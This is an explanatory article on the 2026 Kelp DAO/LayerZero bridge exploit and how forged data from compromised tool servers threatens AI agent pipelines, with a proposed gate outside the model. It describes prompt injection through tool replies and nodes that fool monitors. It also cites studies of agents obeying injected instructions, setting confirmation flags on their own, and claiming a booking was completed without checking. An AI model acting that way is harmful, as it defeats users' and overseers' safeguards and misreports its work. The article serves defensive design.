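- **April 18, 16:30 UTC.** They flooded external RPC providers with traffic. When these stopped responding, the verifier's failover rule left it dependent on the two altered nodes.
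- **17:35.** The altered nodes had reported a message that Unichain never sent. The verifier had signed it, LayerZero's contracts accepted the signatures, and Kelp's contract released 116,500 rsETH. Only about 224 remained in the reserve.
- **18:21.** Kelp paused its contracts, about 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million*.

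CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence, and to a particular group, TraderTraitor, with medium confidence.

A query to an uncompromised node would have exposed the false message. Hypernative checked several other RPC providers and found that Unichain had sent no such message and destroyed no rsETH. Only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain, and the false message was for a transfer of about 2,300 times that amount.

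Kelp DAO said the attackers later tried to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million at the same price, with a second falsely verified message. Kelp later counted two further forged transactions, which LayerZero's verifier signed and Kelp's pause blocked, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. In its May report, LayerZero denied that the attack compromised any other transactions. That fits Kelp's account only if LayerZero counts only completed thefts, not false signatures.

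The stolen tokens were genuine rsETH, so other services accepted them. The attackers deposited 89,567 of them with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed 82,650 WETH (ETH in token form) against them. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026), Aave estimated its possible bad debt at $123.7 million to $230.1 million, depending on how Kelp divided the losses among holders.

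### True answers for the monitors

The altered nodes gave the verifier false answers about the forged message but gave true answers to other systems, including LayerZero's Scan service, which supplied data to the company's internal monitoring. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the attack, the nodes identified the verifier by its IP address.

A monitor that queried the altered nodes about Unichain and compared their answers with an external provider's would therefore have found no difference. More frequent tests would not have helped, because the nodes could recognize them by their source. Spot checks on a tool server have the same weakness if they come from a different account or network address than the agent's real requests.

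To detect this kind of false answer, an operator has to compare what the verifier itself is told about a chain with what other observers are told. LayerZero is developing a system that does this and raises an alert when the two differ. An alert alone might have come too late in April, since Kelp's contract released the tokens two minutes after the verifier's signatures passed the check on Ethereum. The comparison has to happen before the verifier signs, and a mismatch has to block the signature.

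### Five layers of defence

In its May report, LayerZero goes through five layers of defence and names the party responsible for each:

| Layer | Responsible, according to LayerZero | Result on April 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of verifiers that must sign | Kelp, as owner of the application | Failed, because no second verifier could disagree |
| Number of later blocks required | LayerZero Labs, as operator of the verifier | Applied, but to invented data |
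| Custody of the signing keys | LayerZero Labs | Held |
| Protection of the data that reaches the signers | LayerZero Labs | Failed |
| Signature check on Ethereum | The contract | Held |

The investigation found no evidence that anyone had stolen a signing key. The legitimate keys signed a hash of a false message, and the contract on Ethereum correctly verified that the signatures came from registered signers. Better protection for the keys would not have prevented the attack, because the attackers controlled what the signing servers read.

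The waiting rule also failed. It protects against a real message later dropping out of the chain, but the attackers' nodes could report an invented message along with as many later blocks as the rule required.

Reviewing the contracts' code would not have revealed the danger either. OpenZeppelin, which audits such contracts, points out that the code worked exactly as written. An audit does not normally cover how many verifiers an application requires or where those verifiers get their data.

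### Two missing checks

A fixed quorum of RPC sources inside the verifier could have stopped the attack, but only if the quorum was large enough. Kelp DAO described three RPC nodes, two of which the attackers altered while they flooded the third. The two altered nodes would have met a two-of-three requirement by themselves. By the bounds in the previous section, withstanding two compromised nodes takes three matching answers. With only three sources, all of them would have to agree, so any one of them could stop the bridge.

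Another solution is to count the two internal nodes as one source. LayerZero's April statement described them as independent nodes on separate clusters without a direct connection, but the attackers used one developer's session keys to get into both. This is the shared-credential problem from the previous section. If the verifier had required a matching answer from at least one external provider, it would have signed nothing, because the flood of traffic would have blocked that answer.

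The verifier's exact rule in April is unclear. LayerZero describes the failover but does not say how many matching answers the verifier required. COIN360 reports that Kelp, citing a review by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, said LayerZero's default required an answer from only one RPC node. This account is second-hand, but such a rule would explain why stopping the external source from answering was enough.

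Kelp could also have required a second verifier, such as one run by Google Cloud. In this 2-of-2 configuration, LayerZero's contracts would have waited for both verifiers to sign the same message. If the second verifier had read Unichain through its own nodes, it would have found no message to sign, and the 116,500 rsETH would have stayed in the reserve. Unlike an RPC quorum, which protects every application that uses the verifier, a second verifier protects only the applications that require one. But it still protects them if an attacker steals the first verifier's signing keys, and an RPC quorum does not.

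Two verifiers can share dependencies too. Kelp alleged that many of the same addresses had administrator rights over both LayerZero's verifier and one run by Nethermind, another blockchain company. According to CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026), Kelp listed 15 addresses, which CoinDesk had not verified. Even if the list is accurate, it does not show that one company could sign for the other. LayerZero says that administrators of the standard contract submit signatures to the chain and can delay messages or withdraw fees, but cannot produce signatures or change the list of signers. Shared administrators would still be a good reason to ask whether the two verifiers also use the same RPC nodes.

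(A state proof was not a ready substitute, because recent messages on a second-layer chain such as Unichain have no settled root on Ethereum yet.)

### The dispute over the single verifier

Kelp and LayerZero agree that a single verifier guarded the route from Unichain, but disagree about why. In its April statement, LayerZero called the theft a direct consequence of Kelp's configuration, which went against LayerZero's consistent recommendation to use several verifiers. LayerZero said that it and others had told Kelp about this recommendation. Kelp DAO's *Incident Response* (2026), published the same day, said the compromise occurred in a third party's infrastructure, outside Kelp's own operations.

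On April 20, Kelp answered that a single verifier was the documented default for new tokens of this kind. It also wrote, in the statement quoted by The Block, that the default had been "affirmatively confirmed as appropriate" when it expanded to second-layer chains. Unchained reported that Kelp denied receiving any specific recommendation to change the configuration.

In a longer memo on May 5, Kelp wrote that LayerZero staff had reviewed its configurations in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning that a single verifier was a serious risk. Kelp included a Telegram message in which a LayerZero employee had "no problem" with its use of defaults. CoinDesk could not authenticate the message, but found that LayerZero's quick-start guide and official example listed LayerZero Labs as the only required verifier.

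LayerZero told CoinDesk that its defaults used several verifiers on almost all routes. It said that templates with a single verifier pointed to a dummy contract that rejects every message until the developer chooses a real configuration. It also said that Kelp had started with several verifiers and then "manually downgraded to a 1/1". The May report describes the downgrade as a change from 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 but does not date it. Kelp maintained that LayerZero had approved the configuration, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

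The Telegram message, even if genuine, does not settle the matter, because it approves "defaults" without saying how many verifiers they included. LayerZero's claim about the downgrade is easier to check, since applications store their verifier settings on the chain. But OpenZeppelin describes the configuration as a common default that Kelp set at deployment and never revisited, which contradicts the claim of a later downgrade. Even proof of a downgrade would not show what LayerZero's staff told Kelp in private.

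Kelp's choice was common. yyctrader cites public data on 2,665 active application contracts, of which about 47% required one verifier, 45% required two, and about 5% required three or more. In its April statement, LayerZero reported "zero contagion" to other applications and credited its modular design. That design did protect applications that required another, independent verifier, but any application that relied solely on LayerZero's verifier for messages from Unichain could have been attacked instead.

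Security researcher Sujith Somraaj said he had reported the same attack pattern through LayerZero's bug bounty programme before the theft and that LayerZero had rejected the report. LayerZero confirmed to CoinDesk that the programme excluded single-verifier configurations, because otherwise anyone could appoint themselves as an application's only verifier and claim a reward for attacking it. Excluding these configurations from the bounty was sensible, but it did not justify ignoring the danger they posed to customers.

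Kelp's other main argument was that LayerZero itself operated the nodes. Rekt quotes a developer known as banteg, who objected that this was "not poisoning from outside the trust boundary". Kelp is right about that, regardless of how its configuration came about. LayerZero (2026) conceded on May 8 that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions and that it had not monitored what the verifier was securing.

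### How LayerZero's account changed

LayerZero's April and May accounts also differ on how the attackers altered the two nodes. LayerZero reported in April that they had replaced the program files, but in May that they had changed the running program in memory. The difference matters because hardware attestation could have exposed a replaced file but not a change in memory after launch. The May version is probably more reliable, because Mandiant had by then recovered malicious code from saved copies of the nodes' memory.

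The two accounts also give different start times for the flood of traffic. The April statement puts the flood between 10:20 and 11:40 a.m. Pacific time (17:20 to 18:40 UTC), while the May report puts its start at 16:30 UTC, 50 minutes earlier. The theft at 17:35 UTC came after the flood began in both accounts, so the explanation of the failover does not depend on which is correct.

In April, LayerZero also emphasized that it ran security software on every device and gave its staff only the access they needed. According to the May report, that software was running on the developer's computer but did not detect the attackers' program. The report lists as an improvement that developers' credentials "no longer hold administrator-equivalent access" to the RPC systems, which implies that they had such access before the attack.

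### Which changes would have stopped the attack

LayerZero's verifier now refuses to sign for any application that requires no other verifier. This rule would have stopped the theft, because Kelp required no other verifier. Before signing, the verifier reads the application's settings on the destination chain. That reading needs protection too, because attackers who could falsify it might make an application with one verifier appear to have two. The rule also cannot ensure that the second verifier is independent. On May 5, CoinDesk noted that LayerZero's documentation still listed its own verifier as the only one available on at least two connected chains, so applications there would have to find or run another.

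The verifier now also requires several RPC sources to agree, and these must span different providers, hosting environments and regions. LayerZero does not give the thresholds in its May report. In its May 8 post, it described settings that let an operator require separate quorums of internal nodes, external nodes dedicated to the verifier and external nodes shared with other customers. A rule requiring an external answer would have stopped the April attack, provided the verifier kept enforcing it when the external providers went offline. Attackers could still halt the bridge by flooding those providers, but the tokens would remain in the reserve.

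LayerZero is writing a second version of its verifier software in another language, Rust, and plans to require both versions to sign. Requiring both signatures would protect against a bug in one version, but it would not have stopped the April attack if both versions had read the same altered nodes.

The new access rules would have made the break-in harder. LayerZero replaced the affected cloud systems, shortened the life of login credentials and now checks the user's device at every administrative request. In March, 24 days passed between the infection of the developer's computer and the first recorded use of the session keys, so credentials that expire quickly might have forced the attackers to steal new ones. But the attackers had remote access to that computer, so they might have been able to collect fresh credentials or work through the approved device. The rules lower the chance that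 an attacker reaches an RPC node, but they do not help the verifier detect a false answer.

On May 8, LayerZero announced that it was moving its defaults to five required verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. This would have blocked the forged message if Kelp was relying on the default, as it maintains, but would have changed nothing if Kelp had chosen a single verifier itself, as LayerZero maintains. LayerZero also recommends that several people approve any change to an application's settings. That protects well against a stolen administrator's key, but the attackers in April did not need to change Kelp's settings.

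None of these measures limits how much a single message can release. An hourly cap on withdrawals would have reduced the loss without requiring any information from Unichain, and the cap could have been very low for a route from a chain with 49 rsETH. LayerZero plans to include monitoring of such limits in a new product for companies that issue tokens.

Kelp has moved rsETH to a competing system from Chainlink, which requires at least 16 independent node operators to validate a transfer, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. An attacker could not get a false transfer validated just by corrupting one operator's nodes if the other operators read the source chain through their own nodes.

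## Building the check into an agent pipeline

Checking a state proof or querying a second provider protects the seller only if nobody can release the goods until that check passes. The check therefore has to run in the host's ordinary code, after the model proposes an action and before the host executes it, so that a failed check stops the action whatever the model has concluded.

### A gate outside the model

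If the model decides whether to run the check, the attacker can influence that decision, because the model reads the server's reply first. A compromised server can follow "Deposit confirmed: 40 ETH, finalized" with a claim that the payments team has already verified the deposit and that further lookups will lock the account. Models often accept false tool results even without such claims. *VReAct* (2026), a design for verifying agents' work, therefore requires the controlling software to enforce a check's verdict instead of passing it to the model as advice.

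Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar tested a gate of this kind on two Qwen2.5 models in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). They hid instructions in the data for the agent to do things the user had not requested. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of 156 runs and the larger one in 84%, but the gate let only 1.3% and 7.7% through. A warning in the prompt was much less effective, reducing the rate at which the models followed the hidden instructions from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the rates to 12% and 0%, a better result than the gate's for the larger model, though the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the defence.

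A gate can still admit attacks if its checks are too simple. Of 33 attack variants, a gate with simple argument checks would have admitted 18. A hardened version would have admitted six, and a version that allowed only the actions needed for the task would have admitted one. Strict checks don't have to make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on a tool's arguments and the state of a database can raise task success, because they block changes the agent could not have recovered from.

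These gates restrict what an agent may do, but they don't check whether its information is true. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that lets an agent send a report only to the address listed in a company directory. If an attacker controls the directory, the gate will follow its rule and approve the wrong address. A rule that releases the goods whenever `check_deposit` returns 40 ETH has the same weakness, so the seller's gate has to fetch its own evidence.

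### How trust anchors reach the host

The gate needs the seller's receiving address, the price, an Ethereum checkpoint and a list of RPC providers to judge that evidence. An attacker who controls the tool server can choose any of these that the host gets through it. For example, if the host asks the server for the seller's deposit address, the attacker can return an address of their own that holds 40 ETH. The gate will then accept a genuine state proof for the wrong address, and the seller will ship the goods without being paid.

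The address should come from the seller's wallet and the price from the order, both before the buyer claims to have paid. The operator can get the checkpoint from two unrelated sources, compare them and enter the value in the host's settings. The agent must not be able to edit these settings. It also must not be able to start replacing an expired key, since an attacker could send a message saying that the bank has a new one.

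A tool registry is a convenient place to publish keys and hashes, but if it also distributes the software, it has the same weakness as the Linux Mint website. Docker (2025) announced that its registry ties every MCP server it builds to a specific Git commit, which identifies one exact version of the source code. An operator who copies that identifier into the host's settings can detect a later substitution. If the host instead looks up the identifier in the registry at every start, it could miss the substitution, because an intruder there could change the entry along with the software.

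When no separate source exists, a program can record the server's data at first contact and flag later changes, much as ETDI does with approved tool definitions. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents a program that does this from between the host and the server, without changing either. If the server is already compromised at first contact, the program records the attacker's version. The program can also scan replies for hidden instructions, but this would miss a forged deposit because it contains no such instructions.

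### The deposit from request to release

With these anchors in place, the sale could go as follows:

1. The seller's wallet creates a new address for order 812. The host stores the address, the price of 40 ETH and a deadline in a record that the agent can read but not change.
2. The buyer claims to have paid. The agent calls `check_deposit`, and the compromised server confirms the deposit.
3. The model proposes `release_goods`. This tool accepts an order number and nothing else, so the model cannot pass on the server's amount or its "verified" label.
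4. The gate reads the order record and gets the latest finalized header from its own light client. If the header is more than 30 minutes old, the gate holds the goods.
5. The gate requests a proof of the address's balance from an RPC provider and checks it against the state root. Because the buyer has paid nothing, the provider can prove only that the address is absent or empty. It can also stay silent. The goods stay in the warehouse in each case.
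6. If the buyer had paid, the proof would show 40 ETH. The gate would then mark the order as released *before* calling the warehouse, so that a second proposal could not send the goods twice.
7. After the call, the gate reads the shipping status from the warehouse's system.

Agenra's gate handles the sixth step in the same way. It uses up a permission before running the tool, and a failed attempt does not restore it. A person must then deal with any crash at the warehouse, because an automatic retry could ship the order twice. For the last step, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a check that returns true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because some systems take time to show a change. The host can safely repeat the status lookup, since reading changes nothing, but it should not repeat the shipping order.

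Merchants who sell to agents already face a version of this problem. With x402, a protocol for paying for web services, a merchant typically relies on an outside company, the *facilitator*, to verify a payment and submit it to the blockchain. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which a facilitator approved payments without collecting them, and the merchant provided the service without being paid every time. According to their analysis, a merchant who checks the blockchain independently is safe from such a facilitator.

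*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3,629 of 53,576 merchant servers (6.8%) had used more than one facilitator. It recommends on-chain checks, transaction limits and fallback facilitators. A fallback facilitator lets a merchant keep taking payments during an outage, but it does not detect false responses. The same is true of a fallback list of RPC providers.

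### Evidence for other reads

| Read | Strongest independent evidence | What stays unverified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain balance | State proof checked against a finalized header from the host's own light client | Later changes, and who paid if customers share an address |
| Software package | Publisher's signature or reviewed version, checked against a key or hash stored earlier | Whether the code is harmless, and any code it downloads later |
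| Web fact | Statement signed by the source, or reports with separate origins | Whether the source is right, and hidden copying |
| Private database record | Signature by the record's owner, made on a machine the tool server cannot use | Whether the entry is true; without a signature or second route, the whole record |
| Success of an action | Reading the resulting state by a route that avoids the server that acted | Later reversal, and effects the reading does not cover |

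The entry about later downloads matters for tool servers. *MCP-38* describes a server that downloads its main program from an outside network when it runs, so an attacker can replace that program without changing the package's hash.

A private database is the hardest case because no outside source can confirm its contents. Suppose the seller lets established customers pay later, and the agent reads their credit limits through a tool server. The compromised server reports $80,000 for a customer whose limit is $5,000. If the credit department signs each limit when setting it, the server can only withhold the record or present an old one. The host could also query a copy of the database with separate credentials. That would expose a false response from the tool server, but the copy would repeat any false entry in the database.

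If the seller has neither option, the host can only check whether the value is plausible. *ConfGuard* (2026) does this for industrial maintenance by testing values against a calibrated physical model of the machine. Physics constrains a bearing's temperature fairly tightly but doesn't constrain a credit limit, and in either case an attacker can choose a false value within the plausible range.

An agent's own report is poor evidence that an action succeeded. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight booking and, without looking at the resulting page, told the user that the booking was complete and that it had added both flights to the calendar. The next agent could easily take a calendar entry as proof that the tickets exist. The host should look for the booking in the airline's system, using a different tool server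 from the one that made it.

### Disagreement, silence and old data

The gate also needs rules for checks that give no clear result. In eRPC, a gateway that sends the same request to several RPC providers, the protection depends on the settings. The configuration in its *DVN (LayerZero)* documentation, intended for operators of LayerZero verifiers, queries three providers and requires all three to agree. It sets a ten-second timeout and returns an error if the providers disagree or too few reply. Lower availability is a stated tradeoff. A seller who copied the configuration unchanged would still be exposed, because it accepts a single provider's answer for `eth_getBalance`.

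The general defaults in eRPC's *Consensus* are looser. The gateway queries five providers and requires two matching answers. If enough providers reply but no two agree, it returns an error. If fewer than two give a usable reply, it accepts the most common answer, which may be the only one. It also waits at most a second after the first non-empty answer, so an attacker with a fast node might not need to flood the other providers.

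Another setting makes eRPC prefer non-empty answers to empty ones. This helps applications where missing data is a concern, but the correct answer for a nonexistent deposit is `null`. In the manual's opening example, the gateway asks three providers, requires two matches and settles disputes by accepting the most common valid result. According to the manual's table of rules, one forged receipt would override two correct `null` replies. The manual calls the example illustrative and not tuned for production. Callers can also skip the comparison by adding a header to a request, so the host should remove that header from the agent's requests.

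For the deposit, these rules are safer:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Timeout or error | Retry up to three times within one overall deadline, then hold |
| Too few matching answers | Hold, without lowering the required number |
| Different answers about the same block | Hold, save every answer and alert a person |
| Data older than the limit | Treat as no answer |

Retrying can help with a timeout but rarely settles a disagreement about fixed data. Fedimint's *ThresholdAgreement*, a component of a payment system run by several servers, returns all the conflicting answers and never retries. A server that has fallen behind would not catch up, and each attempt would renew the timeout. A disagreement also does not prove an attack. According to web3-ethereum-defi's *ERPC_CONSENSUS_DISAGREEMENT_CLUE*, nodes of the HyperEVM blockchain intermittently disagree about live price data, and asking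 the same service again cannot resolve the disagreement.

A correct answer can become outdated before the host acts on it. If the goods leave five hours after the check, the gate should repeat the check at dispatch, especially for bank transfers, which the bank may have reversed in the meantime.

Holding on every failure lets an attacker stop the agent by blocking one provider. For a sale, holding is still usually better than proceeding, because an hour's delay costs far less than losing the goods. An agent that manages a loan may not be able to wait, because if the price of the collateral is falling, the lender could sell it while the agent holds. The operator should therefore decide in advance how the agent handles each action when it has no verified data. For the loan, the agent might add a small fixed amount of collateral, which limits the loss if the price report is false. The gate should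 also hold only the affected order, so that an attack on order 812 does not stop the others.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a reply has a 0.1% chance of being false, and a false one would cost the seller $80,000. The expected loss is

0.001 × $80,000 = $80.

A check that catches 98% of false replies prevents $78.40 of this loss. Suppose each check costs $0.05 in fees and $1 in delay, and 1% of honest payments fail it, each taking $20 of staff time to investigate. The false alarms add an average of $0.20 per check, bringing its total cost to $1.25. The check is clearly worthwhile here, and with these figures it saves more than it costs on any order above about $1,280.

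The first check leaves an expected loss of $1.60. To break even, a second check at the same price would have to catch 78% of the false responses the first one missed, which is unlikely if both checks can fail for the same reason.

The 0.1% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because an attacker chooses when to lie. If one reply in 1,000 is false but all the lies concern the largest 2% of orders, the probability of a false reply for those orders is 5%, and the expected loss on an $80,000 order is $4,000. An attacker who knows the $1,280 limit could also stay under it by placing 80 orders of $1,000 each, so the host should apply the limit to the running total of unverified orders. A seller whom a single $80,000 loss would bankrupt should pay for more checking than the expected loss alone would justify.

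Payment systems can similarly wait longer when more money is at stake. For x402 payments on the second-layer chain Base, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those over $10. In their tests, waiting for more blocks raised the delay from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds. A dishonest facilitator can invent the block count, as the altered nodes could in the LayerZero attack, so the merchant has to get it independently of the facilitator.

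### Limits for unverified reads

If the host cannot check the credit limits in the private database, it can still cap the losses. Suppose the agent may release at most $2,000 of goods a day on unverified records, and the accounts department compares those releases with its own files every three days. A compromised server can then cost the seller at most about $6,000 before the department has a chance to notice. The host must calculate the value of each release from its own price list, since an attacker could otherwise report that a $5,000 machine costs $50.

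A delay helps only if new evidence can arrive in the meantime, such as a bank statement or a call from the real customer. Reversible steps help more. A merchant can place a hold on a card and collect the money later, but Wang and colleagues point out that an x402 payment is effectively irreversible once it has settled on the chain. The seller can reserve goods without shipping them, or sell revocable access to software.

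For larger amounts, a person can confirm the action, but operators should not assume their software will ask for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. It estimates that 90% of the destructive tools on servers in the official MCP registry have no built-in confirmation. Some of the others accept a flag such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set. In tests with injected instructions that did not mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded because the model set it anyway.

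If every host prompted for each tool that its server had not marked as safe, the share of application and tool combinations in which a tool flagged as destructive runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the share in which users have to approve harmless tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Trail of Bits warns that frequent requests tire users until they miss signs of an attack or turn the protection off.

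Yao and colleagues assume an honest server, but a compromised one can write the question the seller sees. A seller who reads "40 ETH received. Release the goods?" then knows no more than the model did. The seller has to check somewhere the attacker does not control, such as a wallet on a separate phone, or call the customer on a number stored before the order.

Repeated requests also weaken this protection. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who kept asking for approval, with no gate, obtained a severe action in 92.6% of runs even when the reviewer never tired. The simulations assumed that the reviewer misses one bad request in ten. At that rate, the chance that at least one bad request is approved is 19% after two requests and 65% (1 − 0.9^10) after ten. The host can enforce a limit of two by automatically refusing any further requests for the same order.
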